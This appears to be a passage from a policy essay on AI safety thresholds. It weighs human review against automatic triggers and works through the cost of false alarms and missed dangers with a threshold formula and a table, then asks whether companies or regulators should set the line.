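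Adding a review reduces false alarms but increases missed dangers, because the full measure applies only if both the number and the reviewer indicate danger. If quarterly tests each have a 10% false-alarm rate, a developer with a harmless model can expect an average of 0.4 reviews and 24 days under interim safeguards a year. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten false alarms would reduce wrongful use of the full measure to once in 25 years. But if the number misses 10% of real dangers and the reviewer wrongly clears 10% of the rest, the total miss rate rises to 19%. To offset this, the line should be lower than it would be for an automatic measure, and the reviewer should be able to open a case when the number is below the line, as the Commission can with models below its compute threshold.

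The arrangement could still fail. Reviewers who see many false alarms may start approving models out of habit, and a government may extend the deadline whenever the default would hurt an important company. In a voluntary framework, the company can abolish the default. Amodei's proposal would move the decision into law, but as InfoCom describes it, the law would *allow* a model to be blocked if its capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. The authority could still choose to do nothing, so the default would also have to be written into the law.

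Even with these weaknesses, a review with a strict default suits expensive AI safety measures better than either alternative, because it makes the company respond to a worrying reading without assuming that the reading is correct.

### What false alarms and misses cost

Where the line belongs, for a review or an automatic measure, depends on the cost of each error. Suppose again that 90% of models are harmless with a true value of 95, 10% are dangerous with a true value of 105, and readings have a standard error of 5. The best line is where the expected cost of acting equals that of not acting. With normally distributed errors, it lies at

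line = 100 + 2.5 × ln(9 × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The 9 is the ratio of harmless to dangerous models, and the 2.5 is the squared standard error divided by the 10-point gap between the two groups.

| A miss costs as much as | Best line | False alarms among harmless models | Misses among dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 105.5 | 2% | 54% |
| 9 false alarms | 100.0 | 16% | 16% |
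| 100 false alarms | 94.0 | 58% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 88.2 | 91% | 0.04% |

A developer can therefore justify setting several thresholds on the same indicator. Extra tests are a small burden compared with a missed danger, so a low reading should trigger them. A long pause is a large burden and should require a higher reading, unless the harm it could prevent is extreme. In the last row, the trigger fires for nine out of ten harmless models, so the test is hardly worth running and the developer might as well apply the safeguard to every model.

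The calculation also needs an estimate of how common dangerous models are. If only one in 100 is dangerous, every line in the table moves up by 6 points, which is more than the standard error of the reading. For AI, nobody knows precisely how common dangerous models are or how much harm a catastrophe would do. The economists had the same problem on a smaller scale. Employ America argued in August 2024 that a central bank trying to avoid a recession should prefer an indicator with some false alarms, because waiting for certainty would mean acting too late. Before sending out a $200 billion stimulus payment, a government might reasonably prefer to wait for more certainty.

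A company and the public can also agree on the reading but disagree about where to set the line. The company loses sales and ground to competitors from a false alarm, while most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. If the company treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm and the public treats it as 1,000 times as bad, the company will want the line at 100 and the public at about 88. A model with an honestly reported reading of 95 would then be unrestricted by the company's standard but restricted by the public's. This is a good reason not to let companies set the line alone, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable.
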